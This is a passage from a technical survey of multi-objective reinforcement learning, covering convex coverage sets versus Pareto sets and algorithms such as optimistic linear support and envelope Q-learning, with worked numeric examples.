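Using a construction from a 2009 paper by Peter Vamplew and others, Roijers and colleagues show that such lotteries reach the whole Pareto front of randomised policies. Lotteries over the coverage set can produce any point on the outer surface that its value vectors span. No policy can lie beyond that surface. If one did, some weighting would score that policy above everything in the coverage set, which the previous step rules out. An algorithm can therefore store a finite coverage set and build any of the infinitely many compromises when needed.

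The lottery has to be between neighbours on that surface. If the mixed site is richer, at (6, 6), it dominates a fair draw between A and B, which is still worth (5, 5). A fair draw between A and the mixed site is worth (8, 3), which is undominated and dominates the site at (7.5, 3), the compromise that no weighting selected.

This argument assumes that the user accepts lotteries, which would be hard to defend for a patient's treatment. It also assumes that the user judges a policy by its average results, because on any single run the company still gets ten tonnes of one mineral and none of the other.

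An agent that acts repeatedly can sometimes get the same average without a lottery. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from D. J. White with one state and three actions, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the same action gives (30, 0), (0, 30) or (10, 10). Alternating between the first two actions gives about (15.8, 14.2), which dominates (10, 10). This point lies on the line between (30, 0) and (0, 30), and for any discount factor of at least 0.5, the agent can reach any point on that line with a fixed sequence of these two actions. The cell that needs a Pareto coverage set therefore has to include non-stationary policies. Alternating doesn't help when one early choice settles the outcome, as when the equipment can go to only one site.

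### One randomised policy in place of a lottery

A mixture policy has to store the result of its draw, but a stationary policy can reach the same averages without this memory by randomising afresh at each step. Wakuta (1999), in *A note on the structure of value spaces*, proves this for the faces of the set of value vectors. If the values of some deterministic stationary policies generate a face, every point on it is the value of a randomisation of those policies.

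The simplest explanation uses the occupancy measure, which records the share of discounted time that a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$x^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares sum to 1. Let $\mathbf{r}(s,a)$ be the expected reward vector for taking $a$ in $s$. The value vector is then a linear function of the shares:

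$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} x^{\pi}(s,a)\, \mathbf{r}(s,a)$$

The shares also have to balance. If $\mu(s')$ is the probability of starting in state $s'$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving there from $s$ after action $a$, then

$$\sum_{a} x(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a)$$

In words, the time spent in a state comes from starting there or from arriving from elsewhere. Any non-negative $x$ that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy, which we recover by dividing each action's share by the total for its state:

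$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}$$

The balance equations are linear, so the average of two solutions is also a solution. That average belongs to a stationary policy, which can take any action in states it never visits, and its value vector is the average of the two original value vectors. The value vectors of stationary policies therefore form a convex set.

Averaging occupancy measures is different from averaging instructions. Suppose the company first chooses between site B and the road to site A, and on reaching A chooses whether to dig or wait. Without discounting, a policy that takes the road and digs has value (10, 0). Another policy goes to B and has value (0, 10). Its instruction for site A, which it never uses, is to wait. If we average the instructions, the equipment goes to A half the time and digs on only half of those visits, so the value is (2.5, 5). Averaging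 the occupancy measures instead weights each policy's instructions at a state by how often that policy visits the state. Only the first policy visits A, so the resulting policy chooses between A and B with equal probability and always digs at A, which gives (5, 5).

The balance equations hold for every policy, including those that remember past rewards, so memory cannot improve the averages either. Suppose the agent is equally likely to collect (5, 0) or (3, 3) before it chooses between (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it chooses (0, 5) after (5, 0) and (4, 4) after (3, 3), its totals are (5, 5) and (7, 7), which average (6, 6). An agent that ignores its history and tosses a fair coin also averages (6, 6). Memory gives a randomising agent an advantage here only if utility applies to each episode separately.

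### The shape of the value set

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the value vectors of stationary policies form a convex set when there are finitely many states and actions. Every undominated policy is therefore optimal under some non-negative weighting. Although this convexity follows from occupancy measures, an old tool, Lu and colleagues find the opposite belief in more than a decade of papers, including the survey by Roijers and colleagues. Those papers hold that the set is irregular, so weighted sums must miss part of the Pareto front.

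Others had already proved convexity for mixture policies and for policies that change over time. Lu and colleagues treat stationary policies, the kind that modern reinforcement learning usually looks for. Their main proof starts with a policy that is not optimal under any weights, even negative ones. They show that small changes to its action probabilities can move its value vector in any direction. It follows that every point on the straight line between two such policies' value vectors is the value vector of some policy. They also give the shorter proof from occupancy measures, whose convexity they credit to Lodewijk Kallenberg's 1983 work.

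Their running example has two states, X and Y. In X, action $a$ earns (1, 5) and action $b$ earns (5, 1). In Y, action $a$ earns (10, 1) and action $b$ earns (5, 2). Whatever the agent does, its next state is X or Y with equal probability. The discount factor is 0.5. An agent that starts in X therefore earns 1.5 times its reward in X plus 0.5 times its reward in Y, which gives the following values:

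| Action in X | Action in Y | Value vector | Optimal when the first weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | (4, 8.5) | at most 1/6 |
| a | a | (6.5, 8) | from 1/6 to 1/2 |
| b | a | (12.5, 2) | at least 1/2 |
| b | b | (10, 2.5) | never |

Like the mixed mining site, the policy with value (10, 2.5) is not dominated by any of the other three, and no weighting selects it. But a policy that always takes $a$ in Y, and in X takes $a$ a quarter of the time and $b$ otherwise, has value (11, 3.5), which is better on both objectives.

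The older belief still holds for deterministic policies, whose values here are four separate points. The table of six cases already treats deterministic and randomised policies separately, so the two papers disagree less than the framing suggests. Lu and colleagues stress that almost every point on the front needs a randomised policy, and that training on a weighted sum may not find one, because a randomised compromise can only tie on that sum with the deterministic policies it combines. Their theorem also concerns the set of all stationary policies, and a neural network of fixed size may be unable to represent the one that a particular compromise requires.

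Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, describe the shape more exactly. The value vectors form a polytope, and deterministic policies achieve all its corners. The claim about corners follows from the argument about weightings. Each corner is the only best point for some list of weights, possibly with negative entries. Some deterministic policy is optimal for those weights, so its value must be that corner. Li and colleagues assume that the agent has some chance of starting in each state, but the balance equations define a polytope without that assumption.

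They also prove that, for almost all choices of rewards and transition probabilities, deterministic policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one state. In the example above, (4, 8.5) and (6.5, 8) differ only in Y, while (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2) differ only in X. So with two objectives, an agent can usually reach any compromise on the front by randomising in a single state. When two policies differ in several states, averaging their action probabilities almost always traces a curve instead of the straight line between their values, as happened on the road to site A.

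With three or more objectives, we also have to know which corners can be combined. Li and colleagues give an example with four states, three actions and three objectives in which one corner is on the front, but none of the flat faces that meet there are. Only an edge leading away from that corner is undominated, so lotteries between it and other corners on the front can be dominated. Their test for a face implies that a lottery is undominated exactly when a single strictly positive weighting makes all the policies in it optimal. A convex coverage set therefore contains the policies needed for every compromise, but we still have to work out which combinations of them are undominated.

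Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, extend this analysis to tasks with a fixed number of steps, where rewards and transition probabilities may change between steps. They represent a policy by how often the agent takes each action in each state at each step. These frequencies again satisfy linear equations and form a polytope. The undominated deterministic policies, which here can depend on the step as well as the state, correspond to the polytope's undominated corners.

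### What pairwise comparisons miss

Maximality keeps C unless lotteries are available, because it compares options only in pairs. In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane defend a theory of choice that rejects C with or without lotteries. They note that Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, called such an option "superfluous" in 1954.

They rely on David Pearce's 1984 version of the result that, for any option that is never best, some lottery beats it. They add the axiom that if an option would be unacceptable with lotteries available, it is also unacceptable without them. Maximality violates this axiom in the case of C.

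The case against C holds even if nobody can use a lottery, because A or B beats C under every weighting. An owner who believes that some weighting is correct, without knowing which, therefore knows that C is not the best choice. C is still not the best choice if the owner assigns probabilities to the weightings, because each site's expected score is its score at the average weighting, and A or B beats C there too.

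A cautious owner might still prefer C. If the first weight can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, the lowest possible score is 2.5 for A, 2.5 for B and 4 for C, so a rule that maximises the lowest score picks only C. Schervish and colleagues object that this rule violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which swapping one part of a lottery for something equally good should make no difference. The rule ranks A and B equally, yet replacing a certain B with an even chance of A or B raises the lowest score from 2.5 to 5. They add that rules that break this axiom can lead to incoherent plans when a person makes a sequence of decisions.

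Pairwise comparisons also reveal less about the user. Suppose one owner admits only the weights 0.3 and 0.7, and another also admits every weight in between. A site that beats another at both 0.3 and 0.7 also beats it at every weight in between, so the two owners give the same answers whenever we offer them only two sites. They can differ when we offer them A, B and a third site worth (5, 5). The third site ties for best at 0.5 and loses at every other weight, so under E-admissibility only the second owner keeps it. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that a small menu of this kind exists for every weighting, so choices from menus of more than two options can identify exactly which weightings a person admits.

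These arguments against C assume that the right score is a weighted sum. If an owner's utility is instead the smaller of the two totals, the owner has no weighting to discover, and has a reason to give up C only if the company can choose between policies at random.

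## Algorithms that compute the convex coverage set

With three mining sites, we can write down every value vector and discard those that no weighting selects. This is impractical for most sequential tasks, because even a task with 20 states and 4 actions has about a trillion deterministic policies. Exact algorithms must therefore find the convex coverage set without listing every policy. Some perform the usual reinforcement learning calculations on sets of vectors, some call an ordinary single-reward solver at carefully chosen weights, and one moves along the surface of the value set. Neural-network methods handle much larger tasks but lack the guarantees of exact algorithms.

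### Testing whether a vector is ever best

To discard a dominated vector, it is enough to compare vectors in pairs. Weighted sums need a different test, because A = (10, 0) and B = (0, 10) exclude C = (4, 4) only jointly. Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2015), in *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination*, use a linear program. Given a vector $\mathbf{u}$ and a set $S$ of rivals, it looks for the weighting at which $\mathbf{u}$ does best against its strongest rival:

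$$\max_{\mathbf{w},\,x}\; x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{u}') \ge x \text{ for every } \mathbf{u}' \in S, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1, \quad w_i \ge 0$$

If the maximum $x$ is positive, $\mathbf{u}$ beats every rival at the weighting found. Otherwise, some rival matches or beats $\mathbf{u}$ at every weighting, so $\mathbf{u}$ is not needed. Against A and B, the maximum is $x = -1$ for the mixed site at (4, 4) and $x = 1$ for the richer one at (6, 6), both at equal weights.

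To prune a whole set, their algorithm first removes dominated vectors. It then tests a remaining candidate against the vectors kept so far and discards it if it fails. If the candidate passes, the algorithm keeps the remaining vector that scores highest at the weighting the test found, which may not be the candidate. For example, suppose it has kept A and B and tests (7.5, 3) while (6, 6) is also waiting. The test gives $x = 0.25$ at equal weights, but (6, 6) scores more there, so the algorithm keeps (6, 6). When it tests (7.5, 3) again, the best margin is $-0.3$, so it discards that vector.

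### Convex hull value iteration

Value iteration is a standard way to solve a Markov decision process whose rewards and probabilities are known. For each state $s$ and action $a$, it stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It repeatedly replaces each estimate with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, an update called a Bellman backup.

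Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, store a set of vectors $\mathcal{Q}(s,a)$ in place of the number. Their backup replaces "the best next action" with "every continuation that is best under some weighting":

$$\mathcal{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{r}(s,a) + \gamma \,\text{prune}\bigcup_{a'} \mathcal{Q}(s',a')\right]$$

Adding a reward to a set shifts every vector in it, and discounting shrinks them all. If the next state $s'$ is random, the algorithm takes one vector from each possible next state's set, averages them by probability, and repeats this for every combination. It then prunes the results, because some combinations mix continuations that are not all optimal under any single weighting.

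In the two-state example from Lu and colleagues, the next state is X or Y with equal probability and the discount factor is 0.5. If all values start at zero, the first sweep gives each state its immediate rewards for actions $a$ and $b$, which are {(1, 5), (5, 1)} in X and {(10, 1), (5, 2)} in Y.

In the second sweep, the backup for X adds one vector from each set and multiplies the sum by 0.25, which is the discount factor times the probability of each next state. The four sums are (6, 7), (11, 6), (15, 2) and (10, 3). Since (11, 6) dominates (10, 3), three remain. Multiplying them by 0.25 and adding the reward for $a$ or $b$ gives six candidates for X:

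| Candidate | Action in X | Best when the first weight is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 6.75) | a | at most 1/6 | kept |
| (3.75, 6.5) | a | from 1/6 to 1/2 | kept |
| (4.75, 5.5) | a | exactly 1/2, in a tie | discarded |
| (6.5, 2.75) | b | never | discarded |
| (7.75, 2.5) | b | exactly 1/2, in a tie | discarded |
| (8.75, 1.5) | b | at least 1/2 | kept |

None of the six vectors dominates another, so Pareto pruning would keep them all, and the next backup would have to combine more vectors. In this example, each further sweep halves the remaining error. The three kept vectors approach (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2), which are the values of the policies that are optimal for some weighting.

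Barrett and Narayanan prove the method correct by fixing a weighting and considering only the best score in each set. The best score in a sum of two sets is the sum of their best scores, so the set backup reduces to ordinary value iteration for that weighting, and this holds for every weighting at once. The sets may approach their limits without reaching them, so in practice we stop when a sweep changes the best scores by less than a chosen tolerance. The user can then supply any weights, and the agent takes the action whose set contains the highest weighted sum, without further learning.

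The method targets a convex coverage set of deterministic policies. According to *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020), it can also handle tasks with a fixed number of steps if it computes a set for each step.

Barrett and Narayanan tested convex hull value iteration on a grid in which an agent fetches two resources and may be attacked on two enemy squares. For every non-negative weighting of the objectives, at least one of six policies was optimal. One of the six fetches a single resource and avoids both enemies, while another fetches both resources and walks through both enemy squares.

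The main drawback is the size of the sets, since in the worst case every deterministic policy is best under some weighting. Even with moderately sized sets, the computation grows quickly with the number of objectives $d$. If each set has $n$ vectors, a simple implementation can take about $n^{2\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ times as much computation as ordinary learning, which is 10,000 times as much for ten vectors and four objectives. Barrett and Narayanan think the extra computation is manageable with about five objectives or fewer.

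They prune with geometric routines for convex hulls rather than the linear program above, and suggest two ways to reduce computation. If the user's weights satisfy a known constraint, such as being non-negative, the algorithm needs only part of the hull. It can also store a reason for each pruning decision, such as a weighting at which a kept vector is best. On the next sweep, it checks whether these reasons still hold and rebuilds the hull only if one fails.

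An observer can also use the stored sets to infer another agent's weights. Each action a rational agent takes is consistent with only some weights, so watching several actions narrows the possibilities.

### The same problem with a hidden objective

The linear program comes from work on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent cannot see the full state and must act on the probabilities of the possible states. C. C. White and K. W. Kim had translated multi-objective problems into POMDPs by 1980, and Barrett and Narayanan give a version of the translation.

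Suppose that only one objective counts, that it never changes, and that the agent cannot see its rewards or learn in any other way which objective it is. The probability that objective $i$ is the one that counts is then its weight $w_i$, as in the earlier comparison with bets, and these probabilities stay the same throughout the episode. A policy's expected reward is a linear function of the probabilities, and the best attainable expected reward is the upper surface of many such functions. Algorithms for partially observable problems already store and prune the vectors that form this surface.

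The translation helps less with choosing an algorithm. Partially observable problems often have thousands of hidden states, while multi-objective problems usually have only a few objectives. A method that becomes too slow as the number of hidden states grows can therefore still be practical for multi-objective problems.

### Optimistic linear support

Roijers and colleagues adapted Hsien-Te Cheng's 1988 linear support algorithm into optimistic linear support, whose solver does not have to handle sets of value vectors. The algorithm stores the value vectors found so far and a queue of weightings to test. For each weighting, it calls an ordinary solver that maximises a single reward, then records the value vector of the policy returned.

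With two objectives, each vector's score is a straight line when plotted against the weight $w$, as in the V-shaped drawing of the mining problem. The best known score is the maximum of these lines, and it bends wherever the best vector changes. The weights at these bends are called corner weights, and the solver only needs to test these. The true best score is also a maximum of lines, so it is convex in $w$. Between two neighbouring corner weights, the best known score is a straight line, so the gap between the true and known scores is convex and is largest at one of those two weights. If the solver finds no improvement at any corner weight, no improvement exists at any other weight.

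The algorithm tests the corner with the largest possible gain first. To bound the gain at a corner, a second linear program finds the highest score that a value vector could have there without beating the solver's answers at the weights already tested. No policy needs to achieve this vector, so the bound is optimistic, which gives the algorithm its name.

Here is the full run for A = (10, 0), B = (0, 10) and the richer mixed site at (6, 6):

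| Call | Weight on the first mineral | Best known score | Upper bound | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | A = (10, 0) |
| 2 | 0 | – | – | B = (0, 10) |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | (6, 6) |
| 4 | 0.6 | 6 | 6.8 | nothing better than 6 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 6 | 6.8 | nothing better than 6 |

The first two calls show that no policy yields more than 10 tonnes of either mineral. These limits still allow a policy worth (10, 10), which would score 10 at equal weights. The third call finds (6, 6), which creates new corners at 0.4 and 0.6. It also shows that no policy yields more than 12 tonnes in total, so the best vector still possible at 0.6 is (10, 2), with a score of 6.8. The last two calls find nothing new, the queue is empty, and the algorithm returns all three sites.

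If the mixed site is worth only (4, 4), the solver finds nothing above 5 at equal weights, so the algorithm stops after three calls without producing C.

We can also stop early. After the third call, the value at any weighting can improve by at most 0.8. The algorithm measures the possible gain at each corner as a fraction of the upper bound, about 12% here, and ignores any corner where that fraction is below a tolerance the user sets.

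As before, a weight of zero can let in a dominated policy through a tie. A final check for dominance removes it.

The method can compute the convex coverage set but not the Pareto set, because it only finds policies that are best under some weighting. Its guarantee requires an exact solver. In 2016, Hossam Mossalam and colleagues used a deep neural network as the solver, which lets the method handle larger tasks. But if the network fails to find the best policy at some weighting, the upper bounds can be too low, and the algorithm may skip a corner where it would have found a better policy.

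### How much smaller the convex coverage set is

Roijers and colleagues measured the saving on coordination graphs, a type of team decision in which each agent makes one choice. The team's payoff is a sum of local payoffs that each depend on only a few agents. Coordination graphs have no later states, so they are simpler than Markov decision processes, although a series of them can model some sequential problems.

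Variable elimination removes the agents one at a time, recording each agent's best reply to every combination of its neighbours' choices. With several objectives, it records a set of replies for each combination. Emma Rollón and Javier Larrosa had already built a version that prunes these sets by Pareto dominance. Roijers and colleagues built one that keeps only the replies that are best under some weighting of the objectives, and compared the two versions.

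On random problems with five objectives and ten agents, the Pareto coverage set had 230 vectors on average and the convex coverage set had 65. With 30 agents, the averages were 51,745 and 1,575. The run times also depend on the size of the problem:

| Problem | Objectives | Agents | Pareto pruning | Convex pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random payoffs | 5 | 10 | 0.033 s | 0.238 s |
| Random payoffs | 5 | 28 | 1,650 s | 228 s |
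| Mining company | 2 | 60 | about 2.8 s | about 2.8 s |
| Mining company | 2 | 100 | 21 s | 5.9 s |

Pareto pruning is faster on small problems because comparing pairs takes less computation than solving linear programs. As the number of agents grows, the smaller size of convex coverage sets matters more, because the replies kept for one agent become inputs when the next agent is removed. In the mining problem, each village sends a van of workers to a nearby mine that holds gold and silver. The convex coverage set grew linearly with the number of villages, while the Pareto coverage set grew faster.

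Optimistic linear support was faster still with two objectives. It solved random problems with 110 agents in 71 seconds, while convex pruning took 74 seconds for 85 agents. With a tolerance of 1%, the time for 110 agents fell to 1.3 seconds, and the average number of vectors fell from 44.5 to 5.5. It also found exact solutions to mining problems with 1,000 villages in 218 seconds.

This advantage disappears as objectives are added. With two objectives, there are fewer corner weights than vectors in the final set, and with three there are about twice as many. With more than three, the number of corner weights can grow much faster than the size of the set. With five objectives, optimistic linear support was slower than convex pruning even with a tolerance of 10%.

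The approximate sets may matter more to a person who has to choose from the results. Both 1,575 and 51,745 options are too many to look through, but a committee can discuss five or six. Approximation shrinks the sets less when there are more objectives. For 25 agents and four objectives, a 10% tolerance still left about 222 of 295 vectors.

The payoffs in these tests were mostly independent random numbers, so the ratios may differ in other problems. The gap was far wider in the earlier example with ten sites visited in turn, while in some other tasks the two sets are the same.

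### Walking along the surface

Optimistic linear support solves a new decision problem at every weighting it tests. Li and colleagues solve only one. They use their result that the values of all policies form a polytope, on which deterministic policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in a single state. Their algorithm keeps a queue of corners to explore:

1. Choose any strictly positive weights and solve that single-reward problem. The resulting deterministic policy is the first corner.
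2. Take a corner from the queue. List every policy that differs from it in one state, and calculate their value vectors. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, there are $S(A-1)$ of these neighbours. Discard those that another neighbour dominates.
3. Compute the convex hull of the corner and the remaining neighbours, and find the faces that meet at the corner.
4. Keep the faces that lie on the Pareto front, and add their other corners to the queue unless the algorithm has already found them.
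5. Stop when the queue is empty.

Step 3 works because the faces on the front look the same in this small hull as in the full polytope. Stopping in step 5 is safe because the front is connected. Unless the front is a single corner, each of its corners is joined to another by an edge that also lies on the front.

Step 4 uses the outward normals of the polytope's facets (its flat sides). A face lies on the front if some non-negative combination of the normals of the facets that meet there has only positive entries. The algorithm uses a linear program to search for such a combination, which, when rescaled, is a weighting that makes the whole face optimal. If a face fails this test, the algorithm checks its lower-dimensional faces, such as edges, which can still be on the front.

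In the two-state example, the optimal policy for weights of 0.3 and 0.7 takes $a$ in both states and has value (6.5, 8). Changing its action in X gives (12.5, 2), and changing its action in Y gives (4, 8.5). The edges to these points have outward directions (1, 1) and (1, 5), so both edges are on the front. From either new corner, the only other neighbour is (10, 2.5), and the edges leading there face away from the front. The search ends with three policies and two edges after solving one decision problem.

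The algorithm outputs the full Pareto front of randomised policies, which consists of the corner policies and their undominated mixtures. The corner policies alone form a convex coverage set. Optimistic linear support also finds them, but with three or more objectives it does not determine which of them can be mixed without the result being dominated.

The method requires all the rewards and transition probabilities. It also assumes finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and a nonzero probability of starting in each state. The two-state example always starts in X, but this causes no problem because every policy visits both states. Hand-built problems often have repeated rewards and exact ties, so exceptions to the one-state property may be more common in practice than "almost always" suggests.

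If there are $N$ corners, the cost is roughly

$$C_{\text{solve}} + N\left(S(A-1)\,C_{\text{evaluate}} + C_{\text{prune}} + C_{\text{hull}}\right)$$

where each $C$ is the cost of one operation. Optimistic linear support pays for solving and evaluating a policy at least $N$ times, plus the cost of choosing weights. Li and colleagues argue that their method is cheaper because solving a decision problem takes much longer than evaluating one policy. But the number of evaluations grows with the number of states. With 10,000 states and 4 actions, each corner has 30,000 neighbours, and solving the problem afresh could well be faster.

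The experiments used five or eight states. With three objectives and five to seven actions, the new algorithm found every face of the front. The run time of a simple method that first compares all deterministic policies grew exponentially with the number of actions. With four objectives, optimistic linear support slowed sharply when a few more states or actions were added, while the new algorithm's run time remained manageable. Four objectives is hard for optimistic linear support because the number of corner weights can grow much faster than the number of policies. The experiments do not show which method is better for two objectives and many states.

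### Reusing stored policies

All the methods so far store separate vectors or policies. In 2017, André Barreto and colleagues combined successor features with generalised policy improvement, which makes better use of a small stored set. A successor feature is the expected discounted total of a measured quantity under a policy. If the measured quantities are the rewards, the successor features form the vector $\mathbf{Q}^{\pi}(s,a)$, and its dot product with new weights gives the policy's score under those weights.

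Generalised policy improvement then combines the stored policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$. In each state, it takes the action that looks best if the agent could follow any one of them afterwards:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a}\, \max_{i}\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

If the stored values are exact, the new policy scores at least as well as every stored policy. In the two-state example, suppose we have stored only the policies with values (4, 8.5) and (12.5, 2). At weights of 0.3 and 0.7, they score 7.15 and 5.15. Neither stored policy takes $a$ in both states, but the rule chooses $a$ in both. The resulting policy has value (6.5, 8) and scores 7.55, the best available.

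This improvement does not always reach the optimum. In 2022, Lucas Alegre and colleagues combined successor features with optimistic linear support, using the corner weights to choose which policies to learn next. Their method aims to find the convex coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for every weighting of the objectives.

### One network for all weightings

Large tasks have too many states to store a set of vectors for each one. A weight-conditioned network instead takes the state and the objective weights as input and produces an action or a value vector. During training, the algorithm draws a weighting at random, lets the agent act under it, and updates the network to increase the weighted sum of the objectives. Similar weightings share most of the network, so learning about one helps with the others. Training stops at a preset limit, with no guarantee that the network is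 optimal for any weighting.

Envelope Q-learning, which Runzhe Yang, Xingyuan Sun and Karthik Narasimhan published in 2019, brings this closer to convex hull value iteration. The network stores a vector $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$ for each weighting. When it updates its estimate for $\mathbf{w}$, it also considers the futures that it has learned for other weightings $\mathbf{w}'$, and judges them all by $\mathbf{w}$:

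$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*,\mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*,\mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,\mathbf{w}'}\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s',a',\mathbf{w}')$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ is the target for the update. Suppose the network's estimate for the best continuation is (6, 6) when the first weight is 0.45, but still (10, 0) when it is 0.5. The envelope update can use (6, 6) for the weight of 0.5 immediately. Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, say this update makes learning converge faster than with an earlier weight-conditioned network by Axel Abels and colleagues. The update doesn't change the optimal solution, because once the network is optimal at every weighting, using an estimate from another weighting cannot raise the score.

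Both networks therefore aim at a convex coverage set, though papers often call the result a Pareto front. In *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026) describe the Pareto front as the general goal but train only on weighted sums. They justify this with Lu and colleagues' convexity theorem, although Lu and colleagues warn that training on a weighted sum may miss the randomised compromises.

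Chen and colleagues change what the network learns by adapting reward-free reinforcement learning, which prepares an agent for any reward function it might later receive, not just for weighted sums of a few known rewards. Their network summarises a reward function as a list of numbers $\mathbf{z}$ and learns a policy for each $\mathbf{z}$. An existing reward-free method worked poorly when applied directly, because the agent spent time on behaviour unrelated to the objectives.

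To solve this, they calculate $\mathbf{z}$ from the weighted reward on a small random batch of the agent's past experience. Using all the experience would give nearly the same $\mathbf{z}$ each time for a given weighting, and with two objectives the possible values of $\mathbf{z}$ would fill only a two-dimensional part of a much larger space. Small batches make $\mathbf{z}$ vary, so the network also trains on related reward functions. Another training signal uses the observed rewards directly. The method beat earlier ones across a standard set of multi-objective tasks, and did especially well when training included only a few weightings. The target is still the best policy for each weighted sum.

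### Populations of policies

Other deep methods keep many separate policies. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) describes a general scheme that splits the task into single-reward problems and lets problems with similar weights share information. If each problem scores policies by a weighted sum of the objectives, an exact version of the scheme would produce a convex coverage set. The scheme also allows other scoring functions, including the Tchebycheff function, which can select unsupported policies.

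Hu and Luo's algorithm uses weighted sums, but it is less clear whether it targets the convex coverage set or the Pareto set. At each stage, it calculates how a small change in the network would affect each objective, then chooses the weights that improve all the objectives at the same rate. For example, if the directions of fastest improvement for two objectives are (4, 0) and (0, 2), weights of 0.2 and 0.8 combine them into (0.8, 1.6), which improves both objectives at a rate of 3.2. The weights change as the policy changes, so the final policy need not be optimal for any fixed weighting. The algorithm also keeps every policy that no other policy in its collection dominates, and trains further policies near the largest gaps. Its output can therefore include unsupported policies, but it is not guaranteed to find all of them or to include an optimal policy for every weighting.

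Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026), in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, start from specialist policies, each already trained on one objective. Their method finds a large gap between neighbouring policies and sets the objective weights in proportion to the value vector at the gap's midpoint. It then gathers the specialists' stored experience in the same proportions and trains a new policy to imitate the actions that score well under these weights. The method needs no further interaction with the environment except to evaluate the new policies.

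These weights differ from the corner weights of optimistic linear support. For example, the midpoint between (10, 0) and (6, 6) is (8, 3), which gives the first objective a weight of about 0.73. The corner weight is 0.6, so an exact solver would return (10, 0) at 0.73. The new policy can still fall between the two points because it imitates a mixture of behaviour instead of maximising the weighted sum exactly.

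On five simulated robot tasks, the method produced fronts comparable to or better than those of established methods. Thakar and colleagues say in the abstract that it used 0.001% as many samples as those methods, but elsewhere they say that other methods used up to 1,000 times as many, which would make it 0.1%. Either figure is a large reduction for anyone who already has the specialists. The method keeps all the undominated policies it finds, so it aims for an approximate Pareto set, even though it uses weighted sums to train each new policy.

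## The case for the Pareto set

The mining company's convex coverage set contains only A = (10, 0) and B = (0, 10). But the owner may have good reason to want C = (4, 4), which serves two clients who need different minerals. Suppose a tonne of either mineral sells for 1 unit of money, and each client who receives at least 3 tonnes renews a contract worth another 5. Then A and B each earn 10 + 5 = 15, while C earns 8 + 10 = 18.

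Roijers and colleagues, who devised this example, conclude that anyone who prefers C is using a nonlinear utility function, knowingly or not. An algorithm that returned only A and B would leave the owner 3 units worse off, and the owner would probably never notice, because C would not be on the list.

### The weakest useful assumption

To use the Pareto set, we need to assume only that the user prefers more of any objective when the others stay the same. Roijers and colleagues find it hard to think of a utility function that violates this assumption without a very unnatural notion of reward. If we drop the assumption without replacing it, we cannot discard any policy.

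With this assumption alone, we can discard dominated policies and nothing else. The Tchebycheff function shows why. It scores a policy by how far it falls short of an ideal point $\mathbf{p}$, which is better than every available policy on every objective:

$$\psi(\mathbf{V}) = -\max_i\, w_i\,(p_i - V_i) \;-\; \varepsilon \sum_i w_i\,(p_i - V_i)$$

The first term depends only on the largest weighted shortfall. The second term, with a small $\varepsilon > 0$, makes the score rise whenever any objective improves.

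For any undominated value vector $\mathbf{a}$, making each weight proportional to $1/(p_i - a_i)$ makes the weighted shortfalls of $\mathbf{a}$ all equal. Any different value vector is worse than $\mathbf{a}$ on at least one objective, since otherwise it would dominate $\mathbf{a}$. Its weighted shortfall on that objective is therefore larger than any of $\mathbf{a}$'s. If there are finitely many value vectors and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, $\mathbf{a}$ has the highest score.

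For example, no weighted sum selects the site at (7.5, 3) when A, B and the richer mixed site at (6, 6) are also available. With an ideal point of (11, 11), its shortfalls are 3.5 and 8, and weights inversely proportional to them are about 0.70 and 0.30. Its largest weighted shortfall is then 2.43, compared with 3.35 for A, 3.48 for (6, 6) and 7.65 for B, so minimizing the largest weighted shortfall selects it.

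Every policy in the Pareto set is optimal for some increasing utility function, so we cannot safely discard any until we know more about the user. This argument does not require us to reject E-admissibility, because someone who follows Levi's rule but admits every increasing utility function, instead of only weighted sums, also keeps the whole Pareto set. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: An Ethical Perspective*, add that the same set remains useful if the user's preferences change.

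### Reasons to forbid lotteries

If the company can use only deterministic policies, none of its options dominates C. Choosing between A and B at random with equal probability would dominate C, but the restriction rules that out.

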